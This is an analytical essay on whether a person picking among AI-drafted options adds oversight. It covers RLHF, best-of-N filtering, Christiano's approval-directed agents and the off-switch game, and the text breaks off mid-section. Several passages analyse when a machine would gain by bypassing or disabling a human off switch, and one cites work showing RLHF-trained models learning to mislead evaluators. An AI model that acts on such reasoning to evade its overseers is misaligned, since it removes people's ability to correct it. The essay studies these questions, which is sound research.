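# When choosing among AI proposals trained for approval still adds human oversight

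## Proposals trained for approval, and the argument that choosing among them is redundant

Many AI systems that draft letters, code or plans produce several versions and leave a person to pick one, so nothing goes out until someone approves it. But developers usually train these systems on records of what people approve of, so every version already suits human taste fairly well. It is therefore unclear how much oversight the person's choice adds.

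A customer complains to a furniture shop that a table arrived cracked and three weeks late, and an AI system drafts four replies for the manager. All four apologise, offer a refund or a replacement, and keep to a polite length. The manager reads them and sends the second. Here the AI system is the proposer, the manager is the chooser, and the four drafts are the menu. The manager could also have rejected all four. The fallback outcome is what happens in that case, such as the manager writing a reply by hand or the customer waiting until Monday.

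### How approval training works

Approval training adjusts a model so that its outputs score high on a measure learned from people's past judgements. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. The developer trains a language model to follow instructions, then gathers human preferences and fits a second model to them, and finally tunes the language model so that its outputs score high on the second model.

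The preferences are mostly comparisons. An annotator reads two replies to the same complaint and marks the better one. The second model, called a reward model, learns to predict those marks. It gives each reply a number, the approval score, and the gap between two scores fixes the predicted odds. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the usual formula, which in plain notation is

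P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If A leads by two points, the model predicts that people will prefer it 88% of the time. If A leads by a tenth of a point, the prediction drops to 52.5%, close to chance.

In the last step, the proposer writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer shifts the proposer towards replies that scored well. A penalty keeps the proposer close to the model it started as, because the score is only an estimate of approval and optimizing for it too hard produces replies that score well but read badly. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives the ideal result: the new probability of each reply is proportional to its old probability times e^(score/λ), where a smaller λ means a weaker penalty. If one reply scores two points higher than another, its probability relative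 to the other rises by a factor of about 7 when λ is 1 and about 55 when λ is 0.5.

A developer can also leave the proposer unchanged and filter its output. In best-of-N sampling, the system drafts N replies, scores them all and keeps the top one. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) derives that, leaving ties aside, this multiplies the original probability of a reply by N × p^(N−1), where p is the share of the model's replies that score no higher. The filter works mainly by removing poor drafts. For N = 16, a reply of middling score becomes about 2,000 times rarer, while a reply at the very top becomes only 16 times more common.

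Filtering and tuning are closely related. Sessa and colleagues showed that best-of-N sampling is the solution of a standard RLHF problem, with the logarithm of p as the reward and a penalty that weakens as N grows. They then trained Google's Gemma models to imitate the filtered output with a single draw, which moved the selection from the moment of use into the model's weights. They also point out that taking the best of N from a model that already produces best-of-N output is the same as taking the best of N² from the original. By the same reasoning, if each of the manager's four drafts is already the best of 16, then picking the highest-scoring of the four amounts to picking the best of 64. A manager who judged exactly as the reward model does would only be adding a last round to a selection that began before the menu appeared.

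In this sense, approval training is human selection done in advance. The annotators never saw the complaint about the table, but the reward model extended their verdicts to new cases, so training still removed most of the replies the manager would have thrown away.

How far this holds depends on the task. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, and Lambert describes its contribution as largely style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. A separate stage rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems. Training selects letters to angry customers almost entirely for approval, but it selects software partly by tests that don't depend on anyone's approval.

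### Predicted approval in place of live approval

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) traces the idea of a system that runs on predicted approval to a series of blog posts that the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote in 2014. The central text, *Approval directed agents* on Arbital (a website for explanatory articles), imagines an agent, Arthur, and a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Because Hugh rates almost nothing in person, he can oversee many Arthurs, and the estimates can assume that he has hours to think, assistants and the benefit of hindsight. The quality of Arthur's actions is limited, however, because Arthur acts only on what looks good to both of them. Christiano also considers the limiting case in which Arthur knows exactly what Hugh will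 say and therefore simply does what Hugh would have instructed.

A companion post, Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, turns this into a procedure. Each time the system needs human feedback, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a probability of, say, 0.001%. It consults a person only on heads, but either way it acts on its own prediction of what the person would say if the coin came up heads. A business that answered two million complaints a year this way would refer about twenty of them to a person. Even in those twenty cases, the person's answer may arrive long after the reply has gone out, so it serves as training data and doesn't affect that reply.

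In the furniture shop example, the manager's pick is a live choice, which the actual person makes at the time with the options in view. The counterfactual loop uses a predicted choice, a model's estimate of what that person would have picked. Christiano suggests that the predicted choice might even be better, because the imagined overseer can spend hours on a decision that a real one must make in seconds, and can make it free of emotional pressure. The Arbital post argues that when the predictor is strong, any failure is either a prediction error or a failure that would also have happened under human oversight.

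The same writings still keep a role for the live person. In his Arbital post on approval, Christiano advises that when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur ask the real Hugh even where Arthur correctly knows the answer, because the habit also covers cases where Arthur wrongly believes he knows it. The counterfactual loop also has a safeguard that ordinary approval training often lacks. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano compares it with the usual workflow, in which a developer labels data, trains a system and deploys it. Under counterfactual oversight, any decision may become a labelled example after the system has made it, so the system cannot do well on the labelled cases while doing noticeably worse on the rest. A proposer trained on comparisons collected last year has no such guarantee, so Christiano's case for prediction supports it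 only in part.

Recent research on training still draws on approval. In *MONA* (2025), an overseer approves single steps according to whether they seem likely to help with the task, and the system's foresight comes from that approval rather than from optimizing for distant results. A 2026 post, *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, rejects the algorithms that Christiano proposed for building approval-directed agents but defends the intuition behind them. It also explains that a learned predictor of the overseer's approval is hard to avoid, because an advanced system might need billions or trillions of evaluations of its plans, more than any workforce could supply. According to the post, what happens when the predictor departs from the real overseer is an unsolved problem.

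### The redundancy argument

The manager's situation is milder than Hugh's, since the manager does see every menu. But if a good enough prediction can replace the live person, then a live person who picks among outputs that already embody the prediction may be doing nothing. As a chain of premises the argument runs:

1. Training has already applied the human's standard.
2. The options on the menu are therefore nearly tied by that standard.
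3. What still moves the chooser towards one option is noise, or an error that training shares.
4. So the choice adds no oversight.

Suppose the four drafts have approval scores of 3.1, 3.0, 3.0 and 2.9. The comparison formula, extended to four options, predicts that people will pick the top draft about 28% of the time and the bottom one about 23%. The manager might as well choose at random. Even a manager who always picked the top draft would gain only 0.1 points on average over a random choice.

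The premise about noise and error covers two problems. Noise comes from things like the order of the drafts on the screen or the manager's hurry to get to lunch. Error is more damaging. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists annotators' biases, wordiness and flattery among the things that RLHF can amplify. If annotators liked confident letters a little too much, the reward model learned to score them highly, the proposer learned to write them, and the manager, who is much like the annotators, will probably pick the most confident of the four. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three quantities: what people truly want, what people with limited time approve, and the automatic score that imitates that approval. The score reproduces the mistakes people make when they are short of time, and in the paper's experiments approval went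 up after training while correctness hardly changed. A fault that neither the approval score nor the chooser detects is a shared blind spot. Where one exists, the live choice repeats the mistake and adds a person's approval to it.

The argument is stronger than it may look, but some of its steps don't strictly follow. In the opening premise "the human" means a crowd of annotators, but by the third it means this manager. Selection also doesn't always produce near-ties. The penalty in RLHF deliberately stops the proposer short of the highest scores, and even heavy filtering brings drafts closer together only under some score distributions. If scores follow a bell curve, the scores of drafts that were each the best of 16 are about half as far apart as those of unselected drafts. If high scores tail off more slowly, as in an exponential distribution, they are about a quarter further apart than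 those of unselected drafts.

The main problem, though, is that two drafts can tie exactly on the approval score while one is far better for this customer. The score captures only part of an option's worth to the chooser, and the rest is its unpredicted value. When drafts tie, the decision depends entirely on unpredicted value, so anyone who can see even some of it has something to contribute. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the premise about noise and error. It holds only if the manager sees nothing real that the score missed.

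Replies to the argument can be grouped by which premise is denied. One reply is that an editor who picks among competent drafts may have standards that the annotators lacked. If so, training applied somebody else's standard (against premise 1), and the editor chooses by skill (against premise 3).

Private knowledge, meaning relevant facts that the chooser has and the proposer lacks, counts against the same two premises. For example, the manager may know that this customer's last two orders also arrived broken. The Arbital post on approval-directed agents gives a starker example. Arthur thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. Christiano's remedy is for Hugh to give no credit for lucky risks, or a very large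 penalty for a collapse. That makes Arthur cautious but doesn't tell him whether the bridge is sound, which he could learn by asking Hugh before he drives.

Changes in preferences have a similar effect. The comparisons record what people liked when the developer collected them. If the shop has since decided to stop offering refunds by default, or if customers have grown tired of effusive apologies, the training applied a standard that nobody now holds, and the manager's leaning towards the plainest draft reflects a real change rather than random error. Christiano's randomized consultations would eventually pick up such a change if training continued.

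The veto is the power to reject an option, or the whole menu, without having to name a replacement. The reply based on it challenges the near-tie in premise 2. The drafts may be nearly tied on almost every menu, while one menu in ten thousand includes a letter that admits legal liability for an injury. The options on that menu are far from tied, and the manager needs only enough attention to stop the letter, not fine taste. Even when the options are tied, they may all be worse than the fallback outcome. If four drafts are equally bad, the manager should send none of them.

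### What it means to add oversight

The argument's conclusion is ambiguous because "adds oversight" can mean two things. It can mean that the live choice leads to a better outcome than the system would have reached without it. A shop could test this by sending randomly picked drafts to some customers and manager-picked drafts to others. It can also mean that a person has authority over the outcome, in that the manager's decision determines which letter goes out.

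Christiano's work also draws this distinction. The grant summary for the Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* describes meaningful human control as each decision ultimately reflecting the desires of a human operator, while the AI only supplies capabilities and advice. It says such control becomes increasingly limiting and expensive as AI becomes more capable. The project was to study behaviour shaped instead by what an operator *would* have done. If that prediction were perfect, the outcomes would exactly match those of a live operator, but the two arrangements would still differ because under the predictive one nobody would have decided anything about the cracked table.

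So even if every premise holds, the redundancy argument shows only that the live choice does not improve the outcome. The manager still has the authority to choose which apology goes out. But that authority is limited when the letters are nearly identical, because the proposer has already decided that there will be an apology and roughly what it will offer. If the screen has no button for rejecting all four letters, the manager cannot reverse those decisions.

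## How much a choice among a few options can add

Even if the manager sees something real that the approval score missed, it might be worth very little, and the redundancy argument would then be nearly right. A simple model shows what the size of the gain depends on.

### Choosing among tied options

Let an option's worth to the chooser be its approval score plus its unpredicted value, and suppose for now that all the scores on the menu are equal. The gain from a live choice, compared with taking any one option unread, then depends on four quantities:

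- σ is the spread (standard deviation) of unpredicted value among the options that the proposer might write.
- ρ is the chooser's accuracy, meaning the correlation between the differences in unpredicted value that the chooser perceives and the real ones. It is 1 for perfect sight and 0 for guessing.
- r is the correlation in unpredicted value between options on the same menu. It is close to 1 for drafts that share nearly all their merits and faults.
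- n is the number of options.

If unpredicted value follows a bell curve, the expected gain is

gain = ρ × σ × √(1 − r) × e(n),

where e(n) is the average size of the largest of n independent draws from a standard bell curve. The table *Expected values of normal order statistics* gives e(n) as 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten.

The formula comes from splitting each option's unpredicted value into a part shared by all the options and a part specific to that option. The shared part accounts for a fraction r of the variance. The chooser gets it whichever option they pick, so it doesn't affect the gain from choosing. The specific parts have a standard deviation of σ√(1 − r). A chooser who saw them perfectly would pick the largest, which is on average e(n) standard deviations above the mean. A real chooser picks the option that looks best, but their judgment is partly noise.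 An option that looks one standard deviation above the mean is on average only ρ standard deviations above it, so the gain is multiplied by ρ.

Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed how to derive results for equally correlated draws from those for independent ones. Their result also covers negative correlations, which would apply to options that were deliberately made to contrast. If the merits of one draft are exactly the faults of the other, choosing between them gains about 1.4 times as much as choosing between two unrelated drafts.

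With σ = 1 and ρ = 0.6, the gains are:

| Options on the menu | Independent (r = 0) | Half shared (r = 0.5) | Near-duplicates (r = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.29 |

The manager would need seventeen near-duplicate drafts to gain as much from choosing as they would with two independent drafts, and over a thousand to match four. So a proposer that offers more versions of the same letter adds very little to the manager's power to improve the outcome, and how much the choice adds in practice depends a lot on how alike real AI options are.

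If one unit of worth is £50 of future custom, the manager's choice adds about £31 per complaint when the four replies are independent and about £10 when they are near-duplicates. Either gain could easily be worth more than the two minutes spent reading. But the values of σ and ρ are only illustrative, and with ρ = 0.1 the gains would be £5 and £1.60.

### When the scores differ

Now suppose one of two independent drafts has a higher approval score. A sensible chooser takes the higher-scoring draft unless the other looks better by more than the gap in scores, after allowing for noise in the chooser's impression. With σ = 1 and ρ = 0.6 as before, the gain over always sending the higher-scoring draft is 0.34 when the scores tie, 0.29 when the gap is 0.1, 0.05 when it is 1 and 0.003 when it is 2.

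A choice among options is worth most when their scores are nearly tied, although the redundancy argument is that a near-tie makes the choice redundant. When one option has a clear lead, having a choice rarely changes the decision, and it can do harm if the chooser ignores the score. With a lead of 1, a manager who chose only by the qualities the score leaves out would do 0.16 worse on average than one who sent the top-scoring option unread.

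The lead in score can overstate the lead in true value. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) considers a score equal to true value plus independent noise. When both follow bell curves, each extra point of score adds, on average, only a fraction of a point of true value. That fraction is the variance of true value divided by the variance of the score. If true value and noise have equal variance, a lead of 2 is worth 1, and the gain from asking the manager rises from 0.003 to 0.05.

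*When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) studies a similar division of labour. An algorithm ranks a set of items and shows its top few to a person, who picks one. They succeed if the pick is the best item in the whole set. Both rankings contain errors. The paper proves that if the two are equally accurate and their errors are independent, a shortlist of two gives a better chance of success than either the algorithm or the person alone. The more accurate of the two can sometimes benefit even from a less accurate partner. But the benefit reverses if the person anchors on the algorithm's order, meaning that seeing the order pulls the person's own ranking towards it. Anchoring lowers ρ because the manager's judgement then partly repeats the approval score.

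### Two bits against millions

We can also compare the manager's contribution with the machine's by counting bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A choice among n options conveys at most log₂(n) bits, which is 2 bits for four drafts and 3.3 for ten, and it conveys less when the proposer could have predicted it. If the reward model gave one draft a 97% chance of being picked and the other three 1% each, the manager's pick would convey a quarter of a bit on average. For the four drafts that scored 3.1, 3.0, 3.0 and 2.9, the pick would convey almost 2 bits, though some of that could be noise.

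Much more selection happens before the options appear. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring selection by how improbable an equally good result would be under a random draw, so a one-in-1,024 result counts as 10 bits. By this measure, a best-of-16 filter supplies about 4 bits each time it runs. Gao and colleagues experimented with filters as large as best-of-60,000, which supplies nearly 16 bits. Training draws on far more judgements. The data behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, included 26 million curated preference pairs, each carrying at most one bit.

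A more common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far selection moves the whole distribution of outputs. Mroueh (2024) proved in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that, under fairly general conditions, best-of-n moves it by at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, where a nat is 1.44 bits. For best-of-16 that is 2.6 bits. Beirami and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the true figure can be far lower. For example, if a model has only two equally likely replies, no amount of filtering can move the distribution by more than one bit.

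*Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, by the writer Gwern, estimates how much information a person contributed to one illustration made with the image generator Midjourney. Five to ten rounds of picking the best of four images contributed under 20 bits, about as much as the text prompt. More than 9,000 earlier ratings, which had tuned the generator to Gwern's taste, contributed under 13. The total was under 65 bits. These are all upper limits because many of the choices were predictable. Gwern also estimated that a perfect generator could reach the exact image the user wanted in fewer than 30 best-of-four choices. Current generators take far more effort, partly because they lack information about what the picture is for and partly because users spend choices rejecting mangled hands.

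Two bits against millions makes the manager look irrelevant, but value does not grow in proportion to bits. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, proved a bound that applies to almost any kind of selection. They were studying analysts who run many tests and report the most striking one. If the options' values have spread σ with tails no heavier than a bell curve's, and the choice carries I nats of information about those values, the expected gain is at most

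σ × √(2I).

Because of the square root, the first bit raises the ceiling from zero to 1.18σ, but the 21st raises it by only 0.13σ. The manager's gain of 0.62 in the example with four independent drafts is compatible with a choice that carries as little as 0.28 bits about the drafts' real merits.

Approval training has the same diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) showed that M comparisons can raise the true reward by at most σ × √(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). Here σ is the spread of the reward itself, and p is the share of all possible responses that are candidate answers to a given prompt. If p is one in a million, 26 million comparisons can raise the reward by at most 2.8σ, and a thousand times as many by at most 4.7σ. A limit on KL divergence can lower this ceiling.

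To test the predicted growth, Aouad and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained much smaller models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The square-root-of-a-logarithm curve fitted closely, with R² between 97% and 99%. They concluded that optimizing a reward is much like choosing among independent bell-curve draws with noisy feedback. The model above treats the manager's choice the same way. But because the experiment used no human judges, the results support the bell curve better for the approval score than for unpredicted value.

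A manager's choice among a few drafts can also improve a quality that training never selected for. Suppose there are four drafts, each already the best of 16 by approval score. A manager who applied the same score perfectly would gain 0.58 standard deviations of it, the step from best-of-16 to best-of-64. If the manager instead judged some independent quality perfectly, the gain would be 1.03 standard deviations of that quality, however strongly the proposer had already selected on the score.

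The gain from choosing also depends on the stakes, because it is multiplied by σ. If two drafts differ only in the delivery address for the replacement table and the manager knows where the customer now lives, the manager's one-bit choice decides whether the table arrives. Gao and colleagues similarly warned, when discussing KL divergence, that a very small but well-aimed change to a model can alter its behaviour substantially.

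### The off-switch game

In all the menus so far, the manager had to send something. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a menu with a single proposal that a person can refuse. A robot can carry out an action worth U to a human, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or presses the off switch. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over U and picks the option it expects to be best for the human.

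In the terms used here, the robot is the proposer, the off switch is the veto, and the payoff of 0 is the fallback outcome. A human who presses the switch exactly when U is negative turns every loss into a zero, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). A robot that doesn't ask can do no better than act if U is positive on average and switch itself off otherwise. The value of asking is therefore

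E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

where E stands for the expected value under the robot's beliefs. This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that U could have either sign. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to the theorem that free information never makes a rational decision worse on average.

If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1, asking is worth 0.40. Raising the mean to 1 lowers that to 0.083, and also halving the spread lowers it to 0.004. In the last case the robot is about 98% sure the action is good, and the possible bad outcomes are mostly mild.

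The mathematics is the same as for the choice between two drafts with unequal scores, with the mean in place of the lead. Better prediction reduces the value of some kinds of live choice faster than others. Halving σ halves the gain from choosing among tied drafts, but for a proposal with a mean of 1, halving σ from 1 to 0.5 cuts the value of asking about twentyfold. So as the machine becomes more certain for good reason, a veto over proposals that are probably good becomes nearly worthless on average well before a choice among tied options does. However, a bell curve assigns little probability to rare disasters, and a belief that included them would give the veto more value.

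All this assumes that the human is rational, meaning that they approve the action exactly when it is worth taking. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) tests this assumption on an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an assistant, Rob, considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking outright is worth 10 on average and asking her first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking outright is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5.

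The more confident the machine is, the more accurate the human must be for the question to be worth asking. Suppose Alice sometimes gives the wrong answer. In the first case, Rob should ask unless she errs more than about 31% of the time. In the second case, asking is worse than booking outright if she errs more than about 1.2% of the time, because a mistaken refusal usually loses a good hotel, while a correct refusal only avoids a slightly bad one.

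Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the analysis to any belief about U and any pattern of human error, and stressed that the game covers every situation in which a machine can leave a decision to a person. Their result implies that a machine that would otherwise act does better to ask when the total loss prevented by correct refusals is larger than the total benefit lost to mistaken ones.

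Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had earlier studied a human who chooses well when much is at stake and almost at random when little is. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they found that the value of asking is σ² times the average rate at which approval becomes more likely as U rises, minus |μ| times the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The subtracted term is what the robot would lose if refusals came at random. Their example of a person who should not get a veto is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car, because there is little doubt about what the car should do and the toddler can't tell good driving from bad.

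If the machine is certain of U, asking even a slightly unreliable human is a mistake from the machine's point of view. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion with a different model, in which the robot estimates the human's values from the signals it receives. The robot never disables its off switch if the human is fully rational, but if the human is less than fully rational, it leaves the switch alone only when it is uncertain about those values.

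Neth also distinguishes asking Alice from deferring to her. If Rob could hear Alice's answer and then decide for himself, listening could never hurt him on average. But in the second hotel case with a 2% error rate, he would ask Alice and then book the hotel whatever she said.

In the original game, the human is also the only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with other sources available, the robot might have a reason to disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide alone. Even a machine that had learned the human's preferences perfectly might lack some fact about the situation that she knows, and other versions of the game cover that case.

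Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the game yields the most value when the machine's stated uncertainty matches what the evidence supports. An under-confident machine asks too often to be much use, and an overconfident one is hard to correct. Suppose the evidence supports a mean of 1 and a spread of 1, but the machine uses a spread of 0.5. It will calculate the value of asking as 0.004, when the true value is 0.083. If the human's time is valued at 0.01 per question, the machine will skip a question worth eight times that.

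## The editor who chooses among strong drafts

The gain formula takes the chooser's accuracy as given. Editing offers one reason to expect that accuracy to be well above zero. Suppose the fiction editor of a literary magazine receives 200 stories and prints seven. The editor may be unable to write any of the seven, but a different editor would have produced a different magazine from the same submissions.

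An editor can contribute without being able to write fiction, partly by making different errors from the writers. Someone reading a story for the first time can tell that the first page is confusing more easily than a writer who knows how it ends. The editor also has different standards, because each writer wants to submit a good story while the editor wants a good issue. The editor may turn down an excellent story about a divorce because the issue already has two.

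The analogy overstates how much the furniture-shop manager gains by choosing, because the editor has more options. If stories vary independently and the editor's accuracy is 0.6, keeping the seven that look best out of 200 gains about 1.3σ per story over a random selection. With the same accuracy, a manager choosing one of four drafts gains 0.62σ.

### Picking, ranking, confirming and revising

An editor who ranks four drafts from best to worst conveys up to 4.6 bits of information, compared with 2 for picking one. The extra information doesn't affect which letter goes out today unless the top choice falls through. It is more useful as training data.

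Someone who confirms sees a single draft and accepts or rejects it. This can add almost as much as picking if the person does reject some drafts. Suppose the manager sees up to four independent drafts one at a time and must decide on each before seeing the next. Always accepting the first draft gains nothing. The best strategy is to be demanding at first and less so as the drafts run out. With σ = 1 and an accuracy of 0.6, this strategy gains 0.47, compared with 0.62 for picking from all four at once.

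Revising differs from picking because the result can include text the proposer didn't write. People can also guide the proposer before it writes, for example by supplying an outline. Studies of "human in the loop" writing often combine several of these activities, so a benefit from human involvement may not come from picking.

### Does picking help?

An experiment with haiku tested the effect of human selection alone. Kyoto University's *Basho in the machine* describes how 385 people rated haiku, some by professional poets and some by an AI system. Twenty of the AI haiku were human picks and another twenty were a random sample of the system's output. The university's Japanese account, *人間とAI のコラボレーションは、より創造的なアートにつながる* (2022), explains that the human picks were poems that three other people had rated highly beforehand.

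The picked AI haiku got the highest ratings for beauty, averaging 4.56 out of 7 compared with 4.15 for the professionals' haiku, according to UX Tigers, a website about user experience. The random AI haiku did about as well as the professionals', so picking seems to have raised the AI poems' ratings by roughly 0.4 points. The raters couldn't reliably tell which poems were by AI, but they gave lower scores to the ones they suspected were.

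This is good evidence that picking beats a random draw, but weaker evidence against the redundancy argument, because the experiment didn't compare the pickers with an automatic filter. Kyoto University also notes that the three pickers and many of the 385 raters were amateurs. The pickers may have succeeded because they shared the raters' taste, which a reward model can also learn.

Another experiment found that picking can do harm. Ding, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing the Power of LLMs*, asked 40 people with experience in journalism, editing or writing to produce headlines for 20 news articles. One group picked from three headlines written by GPT-3.5, a 2022 language model. A second group first chose keywords for the model to emphasise, and a third did the same but could also edit their pick. A fourth group wrote headlines unaided. Twenty evaluators then ranked the results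 from 1 (best) to 6, along with each article's original headline and an AI headline that no person had chosen or changed.

| How the headline was produced | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Original headline | 3.2 |
| AI alone | 3.2 |
| Keywords, then picking | 3.4 |
| Keywords, picking and editing | 3.4 |
| Picking from three | 3.7 |
| Writing unaided | 3.8 |

If the three headlines on each menu were as good as the AI's single one, even picking at random would have matched the AI. So either the menus were worse, the pickers preferred headlines the evaluators liked less, or the difference was due to chance. The reported p-value of under 0.01 overstates the evidence against chance, because the evaluators ranked the same 20 AI-alone headlines repeatedly.

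The edits suggest how participants' tastes might have differed from the evaluators'. Participants often toned headlines down, for example by changing "ruining the environment" to "contributing to climate change". That may be a sound editorial standard, but the evaluators also judged headlines on attractiveness.

### A person's ranking against a model's

The redundancy argument is about a live choice that follows a predicted one, so it is more relevant to compare a person's selection with a model's. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) made such a comparison as part of a larger study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They used Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate 4,000 research ideas on each of seven topics in language processing, but only about 200 per topic were distinct.

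The same model then ranked the ideas in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. Si and colleagues had first tested whether it could tell accepted conference papers from rejected ones, which it did 71.4% of the time. The study's first author also selected ideas from the output by hand. Each method produced 49 ideas, with 17 on both lists. Human experts contributed another 49. A language model rewrote all the ideas in a uniform style, and 79 researchers then reviewed them without knowing their origin.

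To cancel out the effect of lenient and harsh reviewers, the study compared each reviewer's average scores for AI and human ideas. On overall quality, scored out of 10, the AI ideas selected by the model averaged 0.24 points higher than the human ideas (p = 0.36), and those selected by a person averaged 0.66 points higher (p = 0.01).

The two p-values alone don't show that the person selected better than the model, since they come from separate comparisons with human ideas. But the published averages allow a rough direct comparison. With each idea counted once, the model's list averaged 4.83 and the person's 5.32. The lists share 17 ideas, so the whole difference comes from the other 32 ideas on each list. Among those, the person's choices averaged about 0.75 points higher, a little over two standard errors.

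That is moderately strong evidence that this person added something the model's ranking lacked. However, the study had only one selector, who had also helped design it, so we can infer little about how well researchers in general would do. The person's advantage also didn't extend to novelty, where the model's selection beat the human ideas by 0.94 points and the person's selection beat them by 0.86.

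The reviewers' judgements were noisy. When Si and colleagues used half the reviewers to identify the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed 56.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The best automatic evaluator scored 53.3%.

A later experiment tested whether the ideas that reviewers liked led to good research. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea from either an expert or the AI. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their idea and writing a short paper. Then 58 reviewers judged the finished projects, again without knowing whether an expert or the AI had proposed the idea.

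The AI ideas' average overall score fell from 5.38 before the work to 3.41 after it, while the human ideas' fell from 4.60 to 3.97. The difference between the two drops is statistically significant. After the work, the AI ideas scored lower than the human ideas on all four measures, although with so few projects those gaps could be due to chance.

Reviewers of the original proposals often assumed that a method would work, or praised an experiment that turned out to be impractical. They were impressed by one AI proposal's plan to recruit native speakers of many languages. The researcher who carried it out replaced the native speakers with an automatic judge, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers dropped the human evaluation from six AI ideas in this way, but excluding those ideas didn't change the conclusions.

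In general, scores before the work only weakly predicted scores after it. AI ideas that had seemed more exciting tended to be rated somewhat less exciting afterwards. The follow-up compared AI ideas with human ones, not the person's selection with the model's, so the 0.75-point advantage may reflect better research ideas or only proposals that appealed more to readers. If the selector and the reviewers were both drawn to plans that sounded exciting but wouldn't work, a second reader with the same taste wouldn't have helped.

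### Weak players with a strong adviser

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) designed a wildfire game for *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*. The player sees a forest of 100 tiles, some burning, and puts out one burning tile at a time while the fire spreads at random. The score is the number of healthy tiles left at the end, so the results don't depend on anybody's taste. The 1,600 participants played 16,000 games in total.

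An AI trained on the game's reward narrowed the choice at each step. It gave every burning tile a value, and the system rescaled these values from 0 for the worst tile to 1 for the best. The player could then choose any tile whose value was within ε of the best. Suppose four burning tiles have values of 1, 0.95, 0.7 and 0. With ε = 0 only the first is available, so the AI in effect makes the decision alone. With ε = 0.1 the player can also choose the second, with ε = 0.4 the third, and with ε = 1 any of the four.

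The system also gives every tile except the best one the same small random boost, so a tile just outside the limit sometimes gets in. Average results then change smoothly as ε changes, so a search algorithm can find the best setting without testing every value thoroughly.

At the best setting, around 0.1, players choosing from the AI's narrowed menu did 29.65% better than unaided players and 2.31% better than the AI alone. Most of the improvement came from the AI. If unaided players lost 100 tiles, the AI alone would lose about 72 and players using the menu about 70. The researchers tried many settings and reported the best, so the 2.31% may be slightly inflated.

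Still, these players resemble the editor who couldn't have written any of the stories. They were far worse than the AI on their own, yet their choices among its preferred moves improved on its first choice. The AI received the state of the game as its input, so the players probably helped by making different mistakes rather than by knowing extra facts. But the AI had learned from the game's reward, not from the players' approval, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an AI has learned the taste of the person choosing.

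The restriction to the menu was deliberate. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment on classification in which experts did worse when they could also give answers that weren't on the menu. They sometimes found the right answer when the menu lacked it, but more often they gave a wrong answer when the right one was on the menu.

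De Toni and colleagues also show that the best menu depends on which mistakes the chooser makes. In their example, a model correctly gives three possible answers probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. The expert never confuses the second answer with the third but often picks the first by mistake. The expert is right 49% of the time when choosing among all three, and 60% of the time when choosing between only the second and third, even though that menu leaves out the most likely answer. Always taking the most likely answer would be right 40% of the time.

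### Confirming what the AI wrote

Hosanagar and Ahn (2024), in *Designing Human and Generative AI Collaboration*, studied what happens when people have less influence than an editor. They had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 the next. They randomly assigned each student to one of three arrangements for the second story. In the first, the AI did everything and the student could only accept or reject its output. In the second, the student came up with the idea and outline, and the AI did the drafting and editing, subject to the student's approval. In the third, the student and the AI worked together throughout.

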